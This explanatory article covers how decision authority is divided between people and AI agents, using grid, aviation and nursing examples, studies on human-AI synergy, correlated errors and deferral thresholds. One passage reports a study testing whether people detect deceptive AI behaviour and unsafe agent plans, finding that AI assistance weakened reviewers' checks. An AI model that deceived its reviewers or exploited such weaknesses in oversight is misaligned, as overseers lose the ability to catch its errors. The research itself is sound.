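# Shared decision authority between humans and AI agents

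## What does it mean for a person and an AI agent to share a decision?

A person and an AI agent share decision authority when each has the power to settle part of the same decision. Decision authority is the recognised power to settle a question and put the answer into effect. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, software or machinery, rather than only giving advice. The problem of dividing decision authority is older than AI, and engineers have worked on it since the mid-twentieth century, first in aviation and later in cars, railways and power grids.

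A person and an AI agent share a decision when the agent has authority over some part or stage of it, or over some class of cases, and its choices there stand without anyone's approval. This differs from human-in-the-loop oversight, in which the AI proposes or acts, a person approves, monitors or stops it, and that person can approve or undo the whole decision.

### One overloaded line, three arrangements

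Too much current heats a power line until it expands, and past a certain point protective equipment disconnects it. Engineers in the control room can prevent this by changing how the grid is connected, shifting generation between plants, limiting consumption or drawing on batteries. The latest time to choose a measure is the deadline minus the time the measure needs to take effect. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Last Time To Decide". If the line will disconnect at 14:20, a gas plant needs twelve minutes to change its output, and a battery needs one, the operator can choose the plant until 14:08 and the battery until 14:19.

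In the first arrangement, the AI only advises. It works out which measures would relieve the line, and the operator picks one and carries it out. GridOptions works in roughly this way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a grid operator's control room. The tool gives evidence for and against a range of options, while a simpler tool would give one recommendation to accept or reject.

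The AI can also act while a person supervises. The system detects the overload, selects the battery and starts discharging it. The operator watches and can cancel the order. This is human-in-the-loop oversight, and the decision is still formally hers.

In a shared arrangement, the grid company might give the agent authority over batteries up to 50 megawatts and reserve line switching and cutting power to customers for the operator. The agent discharges the battery at 14:03 without the operator's approval, and she decides whether to change the gas plant's output as well. The company could also divide the work by type of case, so that the agent handles regional lines and the operator handles cross-border ones.

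Railway operators are exploring both supervised automation and joint decision-making, according to Mussi and colleagues. In a highly automated control centre, the AI detects delays, decides how to reschedule trains and carries out the plan, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as delay thresholds. In a joint control centre, people and AI both monitor the traffic and both decide on actions, continuously proposing and validating them. This description leaves open whose choice takes effect when the dispatcher decides to hold a train and the AI decides to release it.

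The formal arrangement can also differ from the real one. An operator who accepts every piece of advice within seconds still has formal authority but no longer exercises it. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* (Luo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a machine's recommendations may effectively determine the outcome while a person nominally approves it, which leaves responsibility in dispute when something goes wrong. Whether a decision is shared therefore depends on what each party is able to do as well as what the rules permit.

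### Ability, authority and responsibility have to match

Human-factors researchers use a small vocabulary to keep these things apart.

Ability is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, select an adequate action and perform it. It includes resources such as time, tools and staff, so a skilled operator with only ten seconds to act may have very little ability. Authority is what an actor is allowed to do. Designers usually grant it in advance, and there are two kinds: authority to carry out a task and authority to change who carries it out. An agent might have the first kind over the battery but not the second, so it can propose taking over more work but can't do so on its own.

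Control means actually influencing events through a loop of perceiving, choosing and acting. Ability and authority make control possible but do not guarantee it, because an operator who has both may be looking at another screen. Responsibility is a duty an actor has before a decision, while accountability means that an identified person or organisation must explain the decision afterwards and bear its consequences. An AI agent can have ability, authority and control, but accountability rests with the people and organisations behind it. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate these terms to the wider question of how people can keep meaningful control over machines.

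Two conditions tie the vocabulary together. Nobody should have authority without the ability to use it, and nobody should bear responsibility without matching authority. Write *B* for the set of tasks an actor is able to perform, *A* for those it has authority to perform and *R* for those it is responsible for. The conditions are then

*R* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *B*,

and it follows that nobody should be responsible for what they are unable to do. For the agent's share of the work, *R* falls on its developers and on the company that deployed it.

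The first condition can fail even if no one changes the rules. Suppose the grid company lets the agent open and close circuit breakers, and then a communications fault leaves the agent with hour-old data on breaker positions. The agent is still allowed to switch lines, but it no longer has the information it needs to predict the effects. A well-designed system would reduce the agent's authority as soon as its data became outdated.

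For the second condition, suppose company rules forbid the operator to override the agent's use of the battery. The agent empties the battery at 14:03, another line overloads half an hour later with no reserve left, and the inquiry blames the operator for the blackout. This is unfair, because nothing she was allowed to do would have kept the battery in reserve. It also does little for safety, because it was the people who wrote the rule who could prevent another blackout like this.

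The arrangement can fail even when both conditions hold. If the operator believes the agent is dealing with the overload, but the agent's software has registered the operator as being in charge, neither acts, even though both have the ability and the authority to do so. If the operator believes they are in charge and the software has registered the agent as being in charge, both intervene, and their actions may work against each other. Having neither act is usually more dangerous, at least in driving, where a car without sufficient control may crash.

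Designers sometimes deliberately give a person authority without the ability to use it well. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, gave its cars the authority to take over when an emergency left the driver too little time to react. The driver kept the authority to override the car, even though they could no longer use it sensibly. The engineers knew this was inconsistent but accepted it because the law at the time required that a driver could always override the automation.

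The conditions are easier to state than to check. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, concedes that authority, autonomy and accountability do not correspond to simple physical measurements, and responsibility rarely has a precise value before an accident. The conditions also apply to one actor at a time, so the operator and the agent can each satisfy them while both hold authority over the same battery. *R* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *B* does not determine which of them prevails.

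### From a list of tasks to levels and stages

In an early attempt to divide work between people and machines, the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, writing about air traffic control in 1951, listed what each did better. People were better at improvising, judging and perceiving patterns, and machines were better at speed, force and routine. Luo and colleagues observe that such a list does not address how roles should change from one stage of a decision to the next, or how to renegotiate them as capabilities evolve. For example, perceiving patterns, which Fitts's list assigned to people, is now among the most common uses of machine learning.

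Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles, replaced the two columns with a scale in 1978. Its best-known version has ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer suggests one course of action. At the next level, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the level after that, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At the highest level, it decides and acts without regard to the person. On this scale, giving the machine more authority always means giving the person less.

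In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing among alternatives and carrying out the choice. Each function has its own level of automation, so a system is described by four levels instead of the single level on the older scale.

An average over the four functions could give the same score to two control rooms, one where a person makes the choice and one where software does. In the first, software collects every measurement, predicts which lines will overload and presents a ranked list; the operator chooses and sends the orders by hand. In the second, the operator reads the instruments and assesses the grid herself, but software selects the measure and executes it unless she objects. The two rooms would also fail differently. A bad forecast would mislead the first operator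 before she had chosen anything, while the second might see the danger but be too slow to stop the wrong response.

The first room also raises a harder problem, because the operator chooses from a list that she did not draw up. If the software leaves out the best measure, her authority gives her less control than it appears to. Engin similarly argues that people using present-day AI models may retain decision authority and still depend on insights from opaque processes, so the machine influences their thinking in ways that a division of tasks does not capture. Engin proposes tracking decision authority, process autonomy (how independently the system works) and accountability separately. For example, an AI system could work alone for hours with no authority to decide anything, or it could decide thousands of small questions while a named manager is accountable for them.

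Engin makes the same criticism of the division into humans "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, but grants that such categories provide clarity in implementation. Regulators, for example, have to decide which requirements apply to which product. That is feasible with a handful of levels, but not with positions on several sliding scales. However, a level works as a summary only if someone has first written down who gathers information, who analyses it, who chooses and who acts.

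### EASA's line between cooperation and collaboration

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tried to combine levels with an explicit account of authority in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper adopts the four functions from Parasuraman and his co-authors and defines authority as "the ability to make decisions without the need for approval from the other member" of the team. It sorts AI systems into the levels below.

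| EASA level | What the AI system does | Authority of the person using it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Supports the person's choice | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically, under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts automatically, under the person's supervision | Partial |
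| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts automatically; the person can override when alerted | Limited |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no person involved | Not applicable |

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, September 2026), a conference paper, adds a Level 0 below these levels for automated information handling with no link to decisions. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

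At level 2A, cooperation, the AI system helps the pilot achieve the pilot's own goal. Designers set the pattern for dividing tasks in advance, and the pilot can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At level 2B, collaboration, the pilot and the system pursue a common goal and can reallocate tasks between them during the flight, so they must communicate and share an understanding of the situation. The system makes some decisions relatively independently.

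EASA illustrates collaboration with an aircraft's descent. The system manages speed, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude (the aircraft's orientation) and trim and does not interfere with the throttles. Either party can hold a given task, but only one holds it at a time, and it can pass to the other later. This is a shared decision in the sense used above, because how the aircraft comes down depends on both the system's choices and the pilot's.

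Cooperation is closer to human-in-the-loop oversight, but the label covers two different situations. In one of EASA's examples, the system decides to continue an automatic landing, and the pilot may overrule it and go around for another attempt. In another, the pilot decides and the system only configures the aircraft for the approach. EASA classifies both as 2A, so even in a scheme that builds on the four functions, a single label may not show who made the choice. The classification also does not change with use. EASA classifies a product by the highest level it can reach, so a system with 2B functions remains 2B even on a flight where the pilot never uses them.

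Collaboration is hard to reconcile with the condition that responsibility should not exceed authority. The pilot has only partial authority at 2B, yet EASA holds that the person consistently remains accountable for the operation, and treats accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice. However, at both 2A and 2B the person must be able to intervene in the AI system's decisions and actions, so a pilot who leaves the throttles alone can still override the system's control of them. That ability justifies holding the pilot accountable, provided the override works.

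### A veto with no time to use it

In the example of the overloaded line, suppose the company's rules give the operator a veto over everything the agent does. At 14:10 the agent announces that it will discharge the battery in one minute. The operator needs three minutes to check the state of the grid and judge whether this is wise. She has a cancel button, but she would have to decide whether to press it before she could finish checking.

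Giving her more time to think does not necessarily help. Suppose the agent waits until 14:18 before acting, so that she has eight minutes. At 14:13 she concludes that it would have been better to move the gas plant and keep the battery in reserve, but the plant had to be chosen by 14:08. If these are the only two measures, she can now only accept the agent's plan or veto it and let the line disconnect.

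A usable veto needs time to judge and time to do something else. If *D* is the deadline, *L* the time the alternative takes to work and *J* the time the person needs to reach a judgement, the agent has to announce its plan no later than

*D* − *L* − *J*.

In this case, the latest time for the announcement is 14:05, which is 14:20 minus twelve minutes minus three. If the announcement comes later, the agent in practice makes the decision, even though the rules give the operator a veto.

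How EASA's scheme would classify such an arrangement depends on what the ability to intervene means. If it means that a control exists and the rules permit its use, the system qualifies for Level 2. If it also means having enough time, the system fails the condition for Level 2 and belongs at a higher level. The second reading seems right, because the override is meant to let a person change the outcome, and EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. But the higher levels do not fit well either. Level 3A is for systems that a person can override when safety requires it, and Level 3B is for systems that operate with nobody involved. An operator who is present and attentive but always too late matches neither description. The 2024 paper left the boundary between 3A and 3B for later work. EASA (2026) released a third issue, covering Level 3, for comment in June. It says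 that in Level 3 operations the person may be remotely present or not present at all.

One repair is to give the operator time to use the veto, by having the agent announce its action earlier or keep a slower alternative open while the operator decides. The other is to withdraw the veto for this class of cases, openly give the agent the authority, and make whoever set its limits responsible. There are also reasons to keep the veto anyway, and the HAVEit engineers had legal grounds for doing so. The same veto may be usable when the overload builds up over an hour. That is a reason to assign authority by class of case, with time as one of the criteria, rather than ask whether a human controls "the system" as a whole. It seems hard to defend keeping a veto that cannot work and then holding the operator responsible for not using it.

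### What sharing requires

Before the operator and the agent can safely share decisions about the overloaded line, the company has to supply five things that dividing up the tasks does not provide. A trust rule defines when one party's judgement stands without the other checking it. For example, the agent may use the battery freely up to 50 megawatts. A priority rule fixes in advance whose decision prevails when the two conflict, much as grid companies' operating rules already designate a lead operator when several control centres have to coordinate. Accountability means that an identified person or organisation must explain the whole decision, including the part the agent decided, and bear its consequences. A fallback is a plan for continuing or stopping safely when the agent cannot or should not go on, for instance because its breaker data are out of date. Resilience is the ability of people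 and machines together to keep working when events go beyond what anyone planned for.

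## Do people and AI decide better together than apart?

Sharing decisions between an operator and an AI agent takes rules, training and supervision that a company could avoid by leaving them all to one or the other. The effort is easiest to justify if the two decide better together than either would alone.

Researchers call it human augmentation when a human-AI pair does better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the pair has to beat whichever of the two is stronger.

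### How a pair can pass one test and fail the other

Suppose an operator working alone picks the right measure for 80 out of 100 overloaded power lines, and an agent working alone picks it for 90. The company has the agent recommend a measure and lets the operator decide. She corrects 4 of the agent's 10 mistakes, but she also overrules it in 8 of the 90 cases where it was right. Together they get 90 + 4 − 8 = 86 right, which is more than the operator alone but fewer than the agent alone.

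When the AI is the stronger party, the pair does better than the AI alone only if the person corrects more mistakes than she introduces by overriding correct decisions. This gets harder as the AI improves. If an agent is right 98 times out of 100, the operator can correct only two decisions and could wrongly override the other 98.

Which test matters depends on the available alternatives. If the law forbids the agent to act alone, the pair should be compared with the operator's 80, and it is an improvement. If the company is free to automate, involving her loses four correct decisions in every hundred, so the company needs some other reason to do it.

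### Two large reviews with the same result

The usual starting point is the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare very different tasks, the meta-analysis used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations.

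On average, human-AI pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the pairs did better by 0.19, but this gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

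Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. The pair beat the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. One of the pooled experiments shows this contrast while keeping the interface the same across tasks and the AI's accuracy at 73%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI on it. This explanation fits the results but is still a hypothesis.

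The pattern is a problem for anyone who wants to share decisions, because a company has most reason to give an agent authority where the agent outperforms its staff. However, in more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI advised and the person made the final decision, so the results provide little evidence about arrangements in which each decides its own part. Only three of the experiments assigned separate sub-tasks in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

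Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the figures. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 but still did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Many of these experiments used older models than the ones now in use, because peer review takes time.

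Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research could show that AI helped people, but not whether the AI would have done better without them.

The 2026 analysis also found better results on both tests when people and AI divided the work. Gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The automated method also adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and a second AI agent that audited another 30 agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include.

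Reviews of narrower fields reach similar conclusions. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, cite a healthcare review in which AI often improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians and AI together rarely outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, name this shortfall the "synergy gap" and argue that designers focus too narrowly on explanations, trust and interfaces. They want designers to consider six elements together: the social and technical setting, assumptions about how people decide, the people involved, the AI's capabilities, the interaction, and how to evaluate the result. The paper grew out of workshops and contains no new measurements, so it suggests where to look for the cause of the gap but doesn't establish which element matters most.

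### Nurses with good and bad predictions

An average over many cases can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University studied this directly in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, which they also describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely.

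For every case, participants saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. The researchers varied the AI's help in four ways:

- no AI help
- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- annotations highlighting the data relevant to the patient's condition
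- both the percentage and the annotations.

When the predictions were most correct, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI, but when the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse than without AI. For example, if a nurse on her own rates emergencies three points more worrying than stable patients, a 60% improvement widens that gap to 4.8 points, a 100% loss closes it, and a 120% loss makes her slightly more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

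The annotations were meant to let participants check a prediction against the evidence, but adding them made little difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the explanatory data did not support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. Annotations alone pushed people in the same directions as predictions, but less strongly.

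Nurses working alone easily handled cases that the algorithm struggled with, but participants who saw a misleading prediction got those cases wrong too. The different strengths that had made the nurses and the algorithm seem well matched were therefore not enough for the nurses to make up for the algorithm's mistakes.

Almost all participants were students, and they worked without colleagues to consult or a patient to examine. The analysis accounted for clinical experience, but twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how an experienced ward team would respond.

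### Joint Activity Testing

The study used Joint Activity Testing, a method the Ohio State laboratory has developed since 2020. Testers give people and the machine a series of cases to work on together, from easy to very hard, and plot their joint performance against the difficulty. One pair may get gradually worse as cases become harder, while another with the same average does very well until its performance suddenly collapses. Engineers call the second kind of system brittle.

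The nursing results show why the average is a poor guide. Suppose every case falls at one extreme or the other, and take the midpoints of the two ranges, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. An AI that is right in nine cases out of ten would then improve average performance by about 43%, and a hospital that looked only at the average would probably buy it. But in the tenth case, its nurses would do worse than if they could not tell the patients apart at all.

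Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that organisations should test the AI together with the people who will use it, and report separately on cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails. They also advise against relying on patching each failure found, because no test covers every situation and a patch can create new weaknesses.

The method is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and choosing the cases takes expertise. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, also hope to predict from the plotted curve how a pair will respond to untested situations. This seems the least secure part of the method because, although a curve may show where performance is starting to fall, it can't show the effect of a kind of failure that was missing from the test.

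### Why a reviewer is not an independent check

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking out and weighing the evidence oneself. Vaccaro and colleagues call this behaviour overreliance and offer it as one reason why human-AI pairs disappoint.

Sometimes people put in less effort. In an experiment summarised by Harvard, recruiters who worked with a visibly flawed AI spent longer on each application and verified its claims, while those with a better AI worked faster and delegated more. But the nursing researchers concluded that their participants had neither slacked nor consciously left the decision to the AI. The prediction seemed to change how they thought about the patient, which telling reviewers to try harder would not fix.

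This undermines a common argument for having a person review an AI's decisions. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer working alone would also be wrong in 100. If their errors are independent, the reviewer would be wrong in only 10 of the AI's 100 bad cases and could catch the other 90.

Human and AI errors are rarely independent, because a case with missing or misleading data is hard for both. Suppose a reviewer and an AI each make 100 errors, 60 of them on the same cases. The reviewer can then catch at most 40 of the AI's errors. If her judgement always prevails, she removes those 40 but introduces 40 in cases the AI got right, so the total is still 100.

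For error rates *a* (the AI) and *h* (the person), the share of cases that both get wrong is

*ah* + φ√[*a*(1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *h*)],

where φ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent and, with equal error rates, 1 when both parties fail on exactly the same cases.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how strongly the errors of people and AI models correlate. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including tests of whether people could spot deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans by AI agents. The correlation was 0.41 between people and an AI model, and 0.60 between two AI models from different companies. If each checker is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong in 47 of every 1,000 cases at a correlation of 0.41, and in 64 at 0.60. A person is thus a better second check than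 another model, but still far worse than an independent check, with which only 10 errors would be shared.

In the study, groups of three people answered 62.5% of the items correctly, and Anthropic's model Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. Always picking the right answer when either the group or Sonnet had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. That would require knowing which answer to pick, and the methods Shi and colleagues tried improved accuracy very little on average.

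The researchers also let people see the AI's work before answering. In one version, people saw up to three candidate answers with short justifications. Sonnet was wrong on 347 of every 1,000 items. People working without help got 127 of those right, while people who saw the candidates got only about 71 right. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with the candidates, because people who saw the candidates did better on the items that the AI had right.

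In another version, Google's model Gemini split each task into parts and people reviewed or completed them. People's accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on items that Gemini alone got wrong it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed that its reviewers were catching fewer of the AI's mistakes. On one set of unsafe plans, reviewers' accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with one kind of assistance and 84.9% with the other. The study was observational, so it does not prove that the assistance caused the drop, although the nursing experiment found much the same thing.

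One remedy would be to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This would take some time, but it would prevent the AI from swaying that first judgement. It would not help with cases that are hard for both the reviewer and the AI.

Correlated errors also limit what a careful person can safely gain from an AI whose quality they don't know. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse a forecaster who has their own estimate and an AI's estimate of the same quantity. Let δ be the weakest link between the AI's estimate and the truth that the forecaster considers possible, γ the strongest link they consider possible between the AI's errors and their own (both measured as covariances), and *v* the share of the variation in their own estimates that is noise. Giving the AI's estimate some weight is guaranteed to help only if

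γ < δ*v*.

For a novice whose estimates are half noise, the shared error can be up to half as large as δ. For an expert whose estimates are one-tenth noise, it must be less than a tenth as large. The better the forecaster already is, the smaller the shared error must be relative to δ. This limit disappears if the forecaster knows exactly how the AI performs, and any new information in the AI's estimate is then useful. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated in real forecasting data. Instructing the model to look for what others had missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

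### When combining does help

A pair can still beat both parties by a wide margin, as the bird experiment shows, and the overlap in errors varies a lot between tasks. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares specially trained language models with a majority of senior experts on 89 items. The models were right on 56 and the experts on 37, but at least one of them was right on 69. Both were wrong on 20, close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were independent, so the experts had something to add despite being much weaker overall. However, 69 is an upper bound calculated with the right answers already known.

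*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also reports a task in which the errors of people and AI hardly overlapped. Across all its tasks, a person could correct the AI in relatively few cases, so the difficulty was finding them.

A more general objection is that laboratory tasks understate what experts can do at work. Many participants are crowdworkers judging unfamiliar material for a few minutes, and the 2026 meta-analysis found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, where combining the two might help most. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the arrangements researchers choose to study may not resemble those organisations use.

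The objection is fair, but it is a better argument for a larger gain over people alone than for synergy. Experts also start from a higher level, and they too can misjudge how much AI helps them. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, an AI research organisation, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Those tools are now old, so the slowdown may not hold today, but the study shows that users' impressions are weak evidence. Morey, Rayo and Woods add that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Short experiments, even with experts, also can't measure the loss of skill that may follow years of AI use.

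Better design may help too. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) draws fourteen design rules from earlier research, meant to help people and machines notice events, make sense of them, adapt, see each other's perspective and coordinate. A preliminary list from the same laboratory puts first the principle that a machine should let people see where its picture of the world is wrong, even when it has not detected the error itself. For example, an agent working from old breaker data could display the age of each reading so that the operator can spot the problem. Rayo does not think following such rules is enough, and still wants the person and machine tested together on hard cases.

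Dividing the work is the most promising way to share decisions, because the operator and the agent can do better together than either would alone, without having to judge each other's answers. Suppose half of the grid company's decisions concern batteries and half concern line switching. The agent is right on 95% of the battery decisions and 75% of the switching decisions, and the operator on 80% and 90%. Either of them alone would be right 85% of the time. If the agent makes the battery decisions and the operator makes the switching decisions, together they are right 92.5% of the time. The operator can then no longer overrule the agent's good battery decisions or correct its bad ones, so the gain depends on the company knowing in advance who is better at each kind of decision.

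## How can a rule say when to rely on the AI?

If a company divides decisions between an operator and an agent according to who is better at each, it has to turn what it knows about them into instructions the operator can follow during a shift. Human-factors researchers first studied this problem as a question of trust.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output. One can occur without the other, for example when an operator trusts an automatic system but has no time to switch it on.

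People can rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Matching it on average is not enough, because the system's ability varies. Suppose the grid company's agent is right 95% of the time on regional lines and 70% of the time on cross-border lines. If an operator trusts it about equally on both, her trust has poor resolution, meaning that large differences in ability produce only small differences in trust. Trust also needs specificity, which means it should depend on the particular function and moment. For example, she should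 rely on the agent less once its breaker data are an hour old.

### Why "appropriate trust" is not a rule

Suppose a company's manual includes the rule "place appropriate trust in the agent". To follow it, an operator would have to know how reliable the agent is on her line with the current data, which is what she needed to learn from the manual. Two operators could do opposite things and both claim to have followed the rule.

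Telling staff to be more suspicious may not help. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%.

A usable trust rule has an observable condition, a threshold and a consequence. For example, if the breaker data are less than a minute old and the agent's confidence is at least 0.90, the agent discharges the battery. Otherwise it defers, meaning it passes the case to a person, here the operator. "The agent acts when it is confident" lacks a threshold, and "take particular care below 0.90" lacks a consequence.

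A rule can depend on whether a decision's premises have been settled, rather than on a confidence score. Jain (2026) proposes such a rule in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* for decisions whose results arrive too late to show whether the AI was right. Software would block an action until every premise it depends on had been settled, unless an expert overrode the block and the system logged the risk. In Jain's example, a teacher is about to move a student on to harder physics because he scored 85% on drills. The decision assumes that drill scores show understanding, so the software prompts the teacher to test that premise first, such as by having the student explain the idea himself. The proposal is untested, and someone still has to decide what evidence settles a premise. Where outcomes can be scored, a numerical threshold is easier to check.

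### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the agent has probability *p* of being right in a given case. An error costs *c*, a person who reviews the case gets it wrong with probability *e*, and the review itself costs *r*. If the agent decides alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. If the person decides, it is *ec* + *r*. The agent should therefore decide when (1 − *p*)*c* ≤ *ec* + *r*, which rearranges to

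*p* ≥ 1 − *e* − *r*/*c*.

If operators err in 8% of cases, a review costs €20 and an error costs €1,000, the threshold is 1 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.90. At that threshold, the expected cost per case is €100 whether the agent or the operator decides, because the operator's €80 in expected errors and €20 in review time equal the agent's €100 in expected errors.

Higher stakes raise the threshold, but it stays just under 0.92 even if an error costs €100,000, because the operator makes mistakes too. A threshold of 0.99 would send her many cases that the agent is more likely to get right than she is. A higher threshold can make sense if the agent's errors do more damage than hers, perhaps because it repeats the same mistake on many lines before anyone notices. If its errors cost €2,000 each and hers €1,000, the threshold rises to 0.95.

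The result also depends on measuring *e* on the right cases. The cases that reach the operator are hard for the agent, and they may be hard for her too. If she errs on 15% of them, the threshold falls to 0.83. A company that kept it at 0.90 would send her cases in which the agent has an 87% chance of being right. The expected cost of each would be €170, compared with €130 if the agent decided. If she works with the agent's answer on the screen, the company should also measure her errors that way, because automation bias can make her perform worse than she would unaided.

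### An overconfident AI

The formula requires the true probability that the agent is right, but the agent supplies only an estimate. Suppose it reports 0.92 in each of a thousand cases but is right in only 85% of them. With the threshold at 0.90, the agent decides all the cases and makes 150 errors, which cost €150,000. The operator, at her original error rate of 8%, would have made 80 errors, and the total cost including her time would have been €100,000, so following the rule cost an extra €50,000.

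If the operator errs on 15% of these cases, the same overconfidence does no harm, because the true probability of 0.85 is still above the threshold of 0.83. Overconfidence does harm when the threshold lies between the true probability and the stated one.

To find out, the company has to group past cases by the agent's reported confidence and count how often the agent was right in each group. It can then let the agent act alone only at confidence levels where it was right at least 90% of the time. But once the agent acts alone, the company may stop learning whether it was right. If the agent discharges the battery and the line holds, nobody knows whether the line would have held anyway. One remedy is to send a random sample of the confident cases to a specialist who has plenty of time and doesn't see the agent's choice.

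Conformal prediction is a more formal approach. Engineers use test cases with known answers to work out how many candidate answers the AI must keep to include the right one, say, 90% of the time. In a new case, the AI acts if only one candidate remains and asks for help if several do. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to determine when a robot should ask a person for help. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) applies the method to choosing among several human experts, without training a new model. The 90% is an average over cases like those in the test, so the method could fail far more often on cross-border lines or after the grid has changed.

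### Training the AI on people's mistakes

A threshold determines which of an already trained AI's answers to use. Learning to defer instead trains the AI to account for the person's strengths and weaknesses. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) adds "defer" to the AI's possible outputs and trains it on past cases that record both the correct answer and the expert's decision. The ideal system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the AI, which is the rule derived above with a review cost of zero.

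Training the two parts together matters most when the AI can't be good at everything. Suppose the operator is excellent on cross-border lines and a small model can master only one type of line. The model might become mediocre at both types if it is trained to be right as often as possible overall. Training it to work with her lets it concentrate on regional lines and leave the cross-border ones to her.

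Mozannar and Sontag tried this on small photographs that crowdworkers had sorted into ten categories. They simulated an average annotator, who was right about 95.2% of the time, by drawing from the crowdworkers' real answers. Their system classified 52% of the images itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and left the rest to the annotator, for an overall accuracy of 96.3%. A simpler method, which estimated the AI's and the annotator's confidence separately and picked the higher, had the AI classify 79% of the images and reached 95.1% accuracy overall. The gain is modest, and most of the experts in the paper were simulated.

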